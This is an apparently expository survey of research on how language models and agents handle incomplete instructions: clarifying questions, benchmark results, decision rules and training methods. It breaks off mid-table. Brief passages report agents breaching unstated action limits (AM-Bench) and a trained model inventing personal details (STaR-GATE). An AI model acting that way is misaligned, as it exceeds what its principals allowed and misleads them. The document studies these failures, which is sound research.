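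A single teacher can also give an instruction whose exact wording matters. Suppose the manager tells an agent to book a flight for no more than $500, and the best flight costs $510. The manager set the limit to avoid checking each booking, and would have to start checking again if the agent could exceed it whenever it thought the manager wouldn't mind. So although a purposive reading might well allow the extra $10, since the manager's purpose was to get to the meeting without wasting money, the agent should book something cheaper or request approval. OpenAI asks the same of its models when a task doesn't fit within the agreed scope.

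## What language models do with incomplete instructions

An agent can request approval only if it notices that something is in doubt. When an instruction omits something important, a language model can ask the teacher about it. It can also state an assumption and carry on, for example by telling the manager, "I assumed you meant Sam Lee." Or it can carry on and give no sign of having noticed the gap.

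Asking takes some of the manager's time. Stating an assumption takes less and still lets the manager correct a wrong guess. If the agent does neither, the manager may not find out about a wrong guess until the wrong Sam replies. Researchers can classify only what a model writes, so some responses that don't mention the gap may come from a model that detected it.

### Vague questions to research agents

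Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied these responses in deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. To learn what people leave out, the team had three junior researchers use an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks on questions from their own work. The researchers reworded each question until the answer was good enough.

In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final one contained information missing from the first. Of these 176 first questions, 45% lacked part of the scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. The researchers shared their logs only when the first answer had failed, so these figures don't show how often people's questions are incomplete in general.

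Wen and colleagues then used a language model to remove the same kinds of information from the questions in three benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. For example, a question about how temperature affects the nets that *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap its prey became a question about "a fungus". They gave both versions of each question to DR Tulu, to another agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, and to GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it met the need expressed in the complete question.

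The table compares complete questions with versions that lacked all three kinds of information. The last three columns show how the agents responded to the vague versions.

| Agent | Benchmark | Score, complete | Score, vague | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
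| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 0.46 | 0.26 | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | ResearchQA | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.52 | 0.38 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | DeepResearch Bench | 0.39 | 0.21 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi | ResearchQA | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi | DeepResearch Bench | 0.43 | 0.26 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

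The scores fell by between just over a quarter and nearly two-thirds. Removing only the scope lowered them significantly in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, as did removing only the technical terms. Removing only the preferences lowered them significantly in four.

Some of this loss was unavoidable, since no agent could have worked out which fungus the user meant. An omission also mattered less when the agent happened to guess right. When a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. But when a question about a drug for moderate-to-severe eczema no longer mentioned severity, the answer still covered severe cases, and the score stayed perfect.

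The vague questions had no significant effect on how often the cited documents supported the claims attached to them. The team could check only two of the three agents, because Tongyi's reports contain no explicit citations. DR Tulu's cited documents supported its claims 50.5% of the time with complete questions and 50.9% with vague ones, and GPT-5.4's did so 70.9% and 68.8% of the time. A reader who judges a report by its citations is therefore unlikely to notice that it answers a different question.

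The agents' searches suggest where their guesses came from. When the user's question was vague, a smaller share of the search terms came from it, and in most cases a larger share appeared neither in the question nor in anything the agent had already searched for or read. Wen and colleagues think these terms came from the model's own knowledge. In Bayesian terms, the teacher had supplied less evidence, so the prior had more influence on the result.

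Only GPT-5.4 asked questions with any frequency. A reply that only asks a question would score badly against these criteria, so if the averages include such replies, they make the decline in the quality of GPT-5.4's reports look larger than it was.

### Why answers with stated assumptions lost more

In three of the four kinds of vague question, answers that stated an assumption lost more of their score than answers with no sign that the model had noticed the vagueness.

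Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents tended to state assumptions when the gap was serious. If a gap is small, an agent can fill it correctly without noticing that there was anything to fill. A simple example shows how this could produce the result even if stating an assumption had no effect on the answer. Suppose half the questions have a small gap, which lowers the score by 10 points, and half have a large gap, which lowers it by 40. The agent states an assumption for 20% of the small gaps and 80% of the large ones. The average losses are:

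With a stated assumption: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 34

Without one: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16

Answers with stated assumptions lose twice as much here only because they go with harder questions. To measure the effect of stating an assumption, researchers would need an agent to answer the same vague questions with and without stating one. They would also need to let the user respond, because the main benefit of a stated assumption is that the user can correct it, and a score for the first report can't include that benefit.

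### Judging a question and answering it

The research agents may not have noticed the gaps, or they may have noticed them without saying so. In *CLAMBER*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) concluded from about 12,000 test items that models were of limited use for identifying ambiguous requests, even when prompted to reason step by step. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) argue that models often recognise ambiguity but don't act on it.

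Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions from a dataset called AmbigQA, whose human annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. They asked each model to answer every question and, separately, to judge whether it was ambiguous.

When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models correctly identified between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, and GPT-4 identified 15%. When asked to answer, the models asked for clarification on between 0.2% and 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. Seven of them gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and the other three did so between 86% and 93% of the time. With relevant Wikipedia passages, the models asked even less often, and none asked about more than 2.4% of the ambiguous questions.

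However, the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, which weakens the claim that they "know". GPT-4o applied the label to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but also to 62% of the clear ones. Given the mix of questions in the test, a question that GPT-4o called ambiguous had this probability of being so:

(0.575 × 0.803) / (0.575 × 0.803 + 0.425 × 0.619) = 64%

Without GPT-4o's judgement, the probability would have been 57.5%, so the judgement added little information. The smaller Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled 68% of ambiguous questions and 63% of clear ones as ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated the two better, at 55% and 30%. Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous may encourage it to look for ambiguity, and almost any question has some.

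The models rarely asked for clarification, and when they did, the question was not always ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, did so for 5.4% of the clear questions and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones.

All ten models were old by 2026. Trivia questions also give a model little reason to ask for clarification. A wrong guess about Annie does no harm, and a model can avoid guessing by naming the actress in each film. Su and Cardie would classify that reply as a direct answer, although it may be more useful than a clarifying question.

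### Incomplete instructions for coding agents

A wrong guess matters more when an agent has to change a program. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a short, vague summary of each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A coding agent received the summary, while another copy of GPT-4o played a user who had the full description and could answer questions.

The agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt mentioned asking. The team then tried three prompts. The first told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, the second that it should check it had all the information it needed, and the third that asking was critical to success. Each agent received some full descriptions and some summaries, and ideally would have asked only about the summaries. The table shows how often agents asked about each type.

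| Model | Task description | "You can ask" | "Check first" | "Asking is critical" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Summary | 56% | 58% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Full | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Summary | 19% | 91% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Full | 0% | 24% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Summary | 43% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Full | 46% | 95% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Summary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
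| Qwen 3 Coder | Full | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the two Claude Sonnet models reliably distinguished the summaries from the full descriptions. With stronger encouragement, Llama generated questions far more often, but it did so for full descriptions as well as summaries, so frequent questions are not in themselves a sign of understanding. Qwen 3 Coder generated none under any of these prompts, although it was about as good at coding as Claude Sonnet 4.

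When a further prompt required the models to ask questions, every model solved more of the vague tasks than it had without asking, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, but Llama reached only 54%. These gains may be larger than real users would see, because the summaries left out more code and error messages than real vague bug reports do, and the simulated user was always available and cooperative.

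*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) took 750 short programming problems and made three incomplete versions of each. One version omitted the goal, another omitted a necessary condition, and the third replaced a precise term with a vague one. For example, "sort" became "organize", which leaves unclear whether the list needs sorting at all and, if it does, whether the order should be ascending or descending.

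GPT-4o wrote correct programs for 89% of the problems when it was given the missing information, but for only 9% when it had to guess. The size of that drop depends on what the researchers removed, since no programmer could reliably solve a problem that only says to "process" a list of numbers. The success rate was lowest for problems with vague terms, at 6.7%, but only slightly higher for those with missing goals (9.8%) or missing conditions (10.4%).

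Li and colleagues also tested how well eleven coding agents could recover the missing information through conversation. The best, GPT-5-Coder, recovered 95% of the missing conditions, and the worst, CodeLlama-70B, recovered 39%. The researchers instructed every agent to ask about anything unclear and not to guess, so these results measure ability rather than default behavior. Some of the paper's tables are also inconsistent with each other, so small differences between agents are unreliable.

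### Underestimating how much is missing

A learner that asks one good question may still not know enough to act. The manager's agent could ask which Sam the manager meant and still move the meeting to a day when the manager is travelling.

In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe MT-InfoSeek, a set of tests they built at Harvard in which they knew exactly how many facts were missing. Suppose a model has to identify a swimming animal that could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Learning whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers will always settle the answer, so three facts are missing. If the model asks about gills first and the answer is yes, it needs only one question, because only the shark has gills.

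In the logic problems, the team asked models how many facts were missing. The models said nothing was missing in only 0.6% of these incomplete problems. But when two facts were missing, the models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. The choices included two numbers below the right one and two above, so the list of options didn't cause the bias.

The models were also poor at naming the missing facts. When two were missing, no model picked exactly the right set more than 40% of the time, and when three were missing, none did so more than 20% of the time. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little. Yet they could solve the logic problems once the team supplied the missing facts.

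Models also tended to stop asking questions too soon. For 12 of the 14 models, conversations with a bad first question but a good second one ended with enough information almost as often as those with a good first question, within five percentage points. In the harder problems, continuing to ask useful questions mattered more than starting with one.

The tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so these weaknesses were not limited to the models of 2023 and 2024. But the 0.6% figure covers only incomplete problems, so it can't rule out the tendency Su and Cardie found to call complete questions incomplete. The logic problems also have fixed rules and a known list of facts to ask about. In an ordinary request, the learner has to work out what might be missing, and the teacher may not know the answer.

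### People and models ask about different things

Rarely asking questions isn't necessarily a fault in a model if people rarely ask them either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compares people with models using 100 conversations from a building game based on Minecraft. In the game, an architect who can see the target structure gives instructions to a builder, who places the blocks.

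Clarifying questions made up 3.1% of what people said. Another 3.7% were questions such as "like that?", which builders used to check work they had already done. People asked about the task, such as what colour the blocks should be or which way they should face, but almost never about what an unclear phrase referred to. When an architect told a builder to put a block on each side of "the previous one", the builder guessed the wrong block, then corrected the work and checked it with the architect. A model in the same position asked which block the architect meant.

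People and models tended to ask about different things. The conversations contained 16 phrases that could refer to more than one thing in the game. People asked about none of them at the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, the model that asked most, asked a relevant question about five. Models asked less about the task than people did, although some of their questions about colour and direction were much like those the human builders asked.

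The counts are small, and the models were older ones. They may have asked about unclear phrases partly because their prompt required a question whenever an instruction might be unclear. People's habits also suit the game. A builder can remove a misplaced block in a second while the architect watches, so acting first and checking afterwards is often quicker than asking. An agent that sends e-mails can't correct its mistakes this easily and shouldn't copy the builders.

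### Results for the newest models

The leading models of late 2026 ask more questions than their predecessors in some settings, but they still don't ask often. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 website tasks. A simulated user restated each task in the words of a particular kind of person, such as a retired person with little technical knowledge. The restatement could leave out requirements or add new ones. The model could ask the user up to five questions.

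On average, the agents met 69% of the requirements when given the original wording and 44% when given the users' versions. In the information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked questions in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model did so in more than 5%. Only 24% of the 609 questions asked across all models and tasks were about a requirement the user had left out. Making GPT-6 Astra ask a question was not enough to recover the loss.

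Silence about missing requirements explains only part of the loss. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent tried to do something the user had asked for and got it wrong. In another 11.2%, the user had asked the agent to stop before finishing, so the agent lost points for obeying. For example, one simulated user wanted to confirm a price before sending an offer. The agent waited and so failed the task, but the user gave it top marks.

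*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of missing information do the most harm. The team tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on 48 computer tasks. They ran each model in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage the information it receives. They made the goal, the context or the limits on the agent's actions unclear or absent, and ran 20,160 trials in all.

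When the goal was unclear or absent, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the limits were unclear or absent, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the limits fell by 73.0 points. An agent can't be expected to obey every rule it hasn't been told, but missing limits are harder for the teacher to notice than a missing goal, because the agent can still finish and appear successful, whereas a missing goal often stops the work.

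Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question these agents asked had led to complete information, the answers would have helped them finish more of the work but would have prevented few of the violations.

### Why training may discourage questions

One proposed explanation for why models rarely ask clarifying questions is that human feedback rewards each reply on its own. Raters usually see the conversation so far and choose between possible next replies. A clarifying question is useful because it leads to a better answer later, but the rater doesn't see that answer.

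Suppose 60% of the people who ask "Who played Annie?" mean the 1982 film and 40% mean the 1999 film. Raters compare two replies, one that names the 1982 actress and one that asks which film the person means. A rater thinking of the 1982 film will probably prefer the first reply because it is complete and correct, while the second doesn't provide an answer yet. If raters could see one more turn, they would find that the direct answer satisfies 60% of people and that the question could lead to the right answer for everyone. A model trained on ratings made without that extra turn learns to guess the most common meaning.

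In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) proposed this explanation and tested a remedy. They trained three small models on preferences that took the next turn into account. A simulated user answered each clarifying question, the model replied again, and the preference depended on whether the final answer matched what that user wanted. If a question and a direct answer did equally well, the direct answer was preferred, so that models wouldn't learn to ask unnecessarily.

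Models trained this way scored 4% to 5% higher than models trained on ordinary preferences, on a measure of how well their answers covered what different users wanted. They were also somewhat better at deciding when to ask. This shows that rating a longer exchange can produce better questions. But the users were simulated and nobody measured what real raters prefer, so the result doesn't show that real raters penalise questions. Zhang and colleagues say only that they "speculate" about the cause. Su and Cardie offer a similar explanation, that models learn not to express uncertainty when doing so isn't rewarded, but they didn't test it.

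Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues provide somewhat more direct evidence, since they saw models ask fewer questions after preference training. Rewarding coding agents for passing tests could have a similar effect even without human raters, because an agent that practises alone has nobody to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that Qwen 3 Coder and similar models make poor use of a user partly because they were trained only to complete tasks.

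But this can't be the whole explanation. In Huang and colleagues' trials, the rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models, so the same model, with the same training, asked more in one harness than in another. The explanation also accounts for a lack of questions better than a lack of stated assumptions. A rater can see a stated assumption and the full answer in the same reply, so judging single replies should do little to discourage stating assumptions. Yet most of the research agents' reports on vague questions contained neither a question nor a stated assumption. Perhaps raters also dislike hedged answers, but it seems at least as likely that the agents often didn't notice that anything was missing.

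Training can change this habit, whatever its cause. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asks about 85.6% of vague instructions. Prompting alone seems to work less well. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting made models either ask about every request, clear or not, or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information.

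## Deciding when to ask and what to ask

A manager would soon stop using an agent that asked about every request. To decide whether a question is worth the interruption, the agent can compare the result it expects if it acts now with the result it expects if it asks first.

### A rule for asking

Suppose an instruction has two possible readings, and the learner gives the likelier one a probability of p. Acting on the right reading is worth 1 and acting on the wrong one costs L. A question costs c, which covers the teacher's time and the delay, and the answer always settles which reading is right. The expected values are:

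Acting now: p − (1 − p) × L

Asking first: 1 − c

Asking is better when 1 − c is larger than p − (1 − p) × L, which simplifies to:

(1 − p)(1 + L) > c

The left side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the difference between success and failure. Suppose p = 0.9 and c = 0.2. If a wrong guess is harmless, L is 0 and the left side is 0.1, so the learner should act. If a wrong guess is harmful enough that L is 9, the left side is 1, so the learner should ask. Putting a reminder on the wrong day of the manager's own calendar might be close to the first case, and e-mailing a confidential budget to the wrong Sam close to the second.

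How confident a learner should be before acting without asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do. With a penalty of c = 0.2 for asking, the learner should ask whenever its confidence p is below 0.8 if mistakes are harmless, but whenever p is below 0.98 if a mistake carries a penalty of 9. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises fixed confidence thresholds because they need tuning for each task or ignore the stakes. Its method weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it. In a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, and its advantage reached 1.36 points of utility when the penalty for asking was high.

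The rule depends on p being calibrated, meaning that a learner that reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. If it is right only 70% of the time, the left side of the rule is 0.3 for a harmless mistake, and the learner should have asked. The learner must also be considering the right reading, since "Lee or Ortiz?" is a poor question if the manager meant a third Sam.

Finally, the teacher has to know the answer. Suppose the teacher answers wrongly with probability e and the learner acts on whatever they say. Asking then pays when:

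(1 − p − e)(1 + L) > c

With p = 0.9, c = 0.2 and a teacher who is always right, asking is worthwhile once the penalty for a mistake exceeds 1. If the teacher is wrong 5% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 3. If the teacher is wrong at least 10% of the time, asking is never worthwhile, because the learner's own guess is at least as reliable. *CAPTURE* (2026) does a similar calculation for assistants that remember their users, where the penalty for asking is a fixed amount plus the chance that the answer is wrong.

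On a long task, the agent also has to decide when to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats this as part of the same problem and cites research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people work. An agent that asks immediately may bother the manager about something it would have found in the next e-mail, but one that waits may have to redo an hour of work.

### Simulating the teacher's answers

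To apply the rule, a language model needs an estimate of its uncertainty about what the teacher means. Its uncertainty about the right response is a poor substitute because it also includes uncertainty about facts. If someone asks who was in Annie, a clarifying question can establish which film they mean, but it won't help if the model lacks information about the cast.

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, propose a method called INTENT-SIM that tries to isolate uncertainty about the meaning:

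1. The model writes the clarifying question it considers most likely.
2. It imagines ten answers that a user might give.
3. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The method calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread. The higher the entropy, the stronger the case for asking.

For example, suppose a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the system could ask whether they mean awards or nominations. The user means awards in 80% of the imagined answers and nominations in 20%, so the entropy is 0.72 bits. Now suppose the system has to translate a sentence containing the word "trunk". The word refers to part of a car in 60% of the imagined answers and a storage chest in 40%, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the system can ask only one question, it should ask about the trunk.

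Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM in six combinations of model and task, using GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models. They scored each method by how often it ranked a request that would benefit from clarification above one that wouldn't, so random ranking would score 0.5. INTENT-SIM was the best of four methods in four of the six combinations, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. On trivia questions with GPT-3, clarifying the 30% of questions that INTENT-SIM ranked highest gave 49% of the improvement from clarifying all of them. A simpler method based on the spread of the model's direct answers did equally well there. With the smaller Llama model, INTENT-SIM's choices gave 26% of the improvement, slightly less than the 30% expected from choosing questions at random.

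These models are old, and newer ones may simulate users better. But the same model that might misread the request also produces the simulated answers, so a reading it never produces adds nothing to the entropy.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, found a way to manage without calibrated probabilities. Their system, KnowNo, decides when a robot should consult a person. In one scenario, someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

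1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a certain threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique for turning unreliable scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. Ren and colleagues collect 400 example scenarios, label the right option in each, and record the probability the model gave that option. For the right option to reach the threshold at least 85% of the time, the system sorts these 400 probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 341st as the threshold. In a new scenario of the same kind, the right option's probability is equally likely to fall into any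 of 401 positions in this list, so the chance that it reaches the threshold is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. The researchers then lower the threshold slightly so that they can be 99% confident that the guarantee holds for the particular examples they collected.

If the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the step, the robot fails only when the right option falls below the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because a bad model only makes the robot ask more often. GPT-3.5, for instance, was biased towards the last two options on the list, whatever they were. KnowNo still met its target with GPT-3.5, but it needed help in 86% of kitchen scenarios, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

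In a test of KnowNo, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target of planning correctly in 75% of trials. It planned correctly in 76%, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. It asked for help on 58% of steps, while a method that relied on the model's raw probabilities needed help on 72% of steps to plan equally well. KnowNo's robot still asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

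The fifth option partly deals with readings that the model has missed, since a person can choose it and say what they want. But the guarantee covers only scenarios like the 400 examples, so a robot that moves to a different kitchen may need new examples. It also limits only how often the robot fails, so a block on the wrong side of a bowl counts the same as a metal bowl in a microwave. In terms of the asking rule, KnowNo controls the chance of a mistake but ignores L and c.

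### Choosing the question

One common way to choose a question is by its expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty. Suppose the manager says only "Move my meeting", and there are four equally probable meetings, two of them with someone called Sam. The uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the agent asks, "Is it the budget review?", the answer is no three times out of four, which leaves three meetings and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If it asks, "Is it with Sam?", two meetings remain either way. The expected gains are:

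Budget review: 2 − 3/4 × 1.58 = 0.81 bits

Sam: 2 − 1 = 1 bit

The question about Sam is better because it divides the possibilities evenly. But an agent that has no idea whether the manager would start a message with "Hi" or "Hello" could also gain 1 bit by asking, though the answer would hardly matter.

The value of information avoids this problem. It is the result the learner expects after hearing the answer, minus the result it expects if it acts now. For a question whose answer removes all uncertainty, this equals (1 − p)(1 + L), the left side of the asking rule. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The question about the table probably matters more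 if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes REVOIR, which uses a language model to make this comparison. REVOIR keeps a short list of things the user might want, written in ordinary language and weighted by how well they fit the conversation. It proposes several actions and scores each against every item on the list. Then it proposes several questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how much the answers would improve its next action. It asks only if the best question's value, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the best action's value.

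In a simulated household, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions in that household satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. When ordinary reasoning models decided for themselves whether to ask, they asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. Thinking longer about a request may make one reading seem more convincing without adding any evidence about what the user wants.

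### Asking a designer to compare rewards

Learners can also ask about a written objective. Inverse reward design treats a designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, but it learns from one finished function. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) instead have the learner ask the designer to make a series of choices between candidate reward functions.

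In their example, Alice is programming an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first penalises only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She then adds a penalty for stops, and it picks a $7 nonstop flight, which is the best available. The assistant now behaves correctly, so Alice makes no more changes. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, so when the available flights change, the assistant buys an overnight one.

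Watching Alice's final choice would never reveal that she dislikes overnight flights, because the best flight in the test was in the daytime. The learner offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't freely choose either, but she prefers the second, so the learner infers that overnight flights need a penalty.

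To choose which reward functions to offer, the method maximises:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the true reward were known

The second term removes questions that Alice would answer more or less at random. If she can't tell two options apart, the learner can't predict her answer, but it won't learn anything from it.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on sets of 100 flights and on a small navigation task. A learner that offered all the reward functions at once learned the most from the first answer, but after about five answers, one that offered only a few at a time did better on new tasks, even if it picked them at random. Offering fewer let it find out how the designer ranks the options below the best one. Picking the questions by information gain improved the results further. In another version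 of the method, the designer adjusts the weight of one or two features, such as price, while the others stay fixed. This may be easier than comparing two reward functions that differ in 20 ways.

Like inverse reward design, the method can't reveal the designer's preferences about anything missing from the training environment, such as the lava in Lavaland. Offering a fixed set of options can also steer the teacher. A manager in a hurry may answer "Lee or Ortiz?" with whichever name seems closer, when an open question would have led to "Neither, I meant the meeting with Sam from the bank."

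### Training models to ask

Developers can train a model on conversations in which questions led to good results, instead of calculating the value of each question. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) used three models for this. The Questioner, a small Mistral model, received an everyday request, such as for a book recommendation. The Roleplayer answered its questions as an invented person, such as a bistro owner in Brooklyn. The Oracle, GPT-4, was given the full description of that person and wrote an ideal reply to the request.

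For each request and person, the Questioner held ten short conversations with the Roleplayer. The team kept the conversation that made the Oracle's reply most probable, then trained the Questioner on its questions from that conversation and on its own final reply. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on 72% of tasks. With two other models as the Roleplayer, the best preference rates were 65% and 62%, so part of the skill was specific to the Roleplayer used in training.

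In one variation, the team trained the Questioner on its questions alone, and it lost the ability to answer and kept asking. In another, they trained it to reproduce the Oracle's replies, and it made up personal details because those replies contained facts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. Most of the improvement seems to come from learning to use the answers, because when the original model wrote the replies using the information the trained model had gathered, its preference rate reached only 57% and then fell back to 50%. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) also identifies answering after clarification as the remaining bottleneck in conversations of this kind.

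Zhang and colleagues trained a model on simulated later turns, rewarding each clarifying question based on the answer it led to. They found that recognising ambiguity and knowing when to ask are different skills. A separate model trained to decide when a clarifying question was needed matched human judgements of ambiguity 59% of the time, compared with 54% for their own model, but their own model's decisions led to slightly better final answers. Their model sometimes avoided asking for clarification of a user's ambiguous question when it couldn't have used the reply.

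Another of their results suggests that simulated users can make asking look more useful than it is. On questions with only one meaning, a version of Llama 3 that always asked scored 42.9, while a version that never asked scored 31.2, even though there was nothing to clarify. The simulated user knew the correct answer, and although the team discarded replies that stated it outright, the rest probably contained hints. A real person who asks who played Annie can't give such hints, because they don't know the answer.

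### Questions the user can answer

People who report software faults often can't answer the questions a programmer would like to ask. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took this into account when training CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for a coding agent. They first removed different categories of information from real bug reports and measured the effect on the agent's success. Removing error messages seemed to reduce success the most, though the differences between categories were not statistically clear.

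CLARITI then received rewards for questions that were not already answered in the report, were specific to the problem, asked about information that tends to matter, and were answerable. A question counted as answerable if the full bug report contained the answer. For example, a user can copy a stack trace from the screen, but few users could describe the order in which the program's internal components run.

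The table shows how many of 250 incomplete tasks the coding agent solved after a simulated user had answered each model's questions.

| Source of the questions | Average number of questions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| CLARITI, no reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| No questions, but the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

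CLARITI completed only three more tasks than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. In a separate comparison, asking more questions past a certain point did not raise the success rate, and a smaller share of the questions were answerable.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the poor result in the fifth row to unanswerable questions, which they say clutter the agent's instructions. This can't be the full explanation. Without that reward, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano's share was also 34%, yet its questions helped the agent solve five percentage points more tasks. Most of CLARITI's own questions couldn't be answered from the full report either, although a real user might know things that aren't in it.

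### People who run out of patience

In the image experiments, Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to find out what a detailed picture should contain. They hid between 1 and 15 details from a description and rewarded the model for the share it recovered by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, recovery rose from 27.7% before training to 78.2% after. Training made no real difference when the models couldn't ask anything, so the improvement came from the questions rather than better guesses. But trained models that could decide when to stop asking usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

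Training with users who might stop answering at any moment did not clearly teach the model to ask its most important questions first, although the team expected it to. With impatient simulated users, the model trained this way recovered 65.9% of the details, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

They then tested the patient-trained model with 76 people over 456 rounds. Each person tried to reproduce a picture by writing a request and answering as many questions as they liked, up to 15. People answered an average of 2.81 questions with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the trained model's pictures were closer to the original. Rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534, but the questions were about 21 words longer, and people read and wrote more in total. Counting questions alone would therefore overstate how much effort the training saved.

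The trained model also seems to have asked fewer yes/no questions, and people's answers contained less hedging and speculation. This fits the worry that narrow questions lead people to agree to something they never had in mind, but the experiment didn't test that directly. The participants could also look up any answer in the finished picture in front of them, whereas someone who asks for a logo may not know what they want until they see one they dislike.

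Most research on clarification uses simulated users, which don't get bored as real users do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated and real users on measures such as how much they reveal in their first two messages, how often they express doubt, and how often they object to a repeated question.

### When the answers make things worse

Simulated users can also be unreliable. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) studied goals that a person leaves out because they wrongly believe the system already knows them. They gave models standard planning puzzles with some goals removed, along with the plan the person expected the system to follow. The models had to name every goal and add none. In one condition, the models answered directly. In the other, they first questioned another model, which knew the goals and played the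 person. The study involved no training.

| Model | Puzzle | Fully correct, no questions | Fully correct, after questions | Added a false goal, no questions | Added a false goal, after questions |
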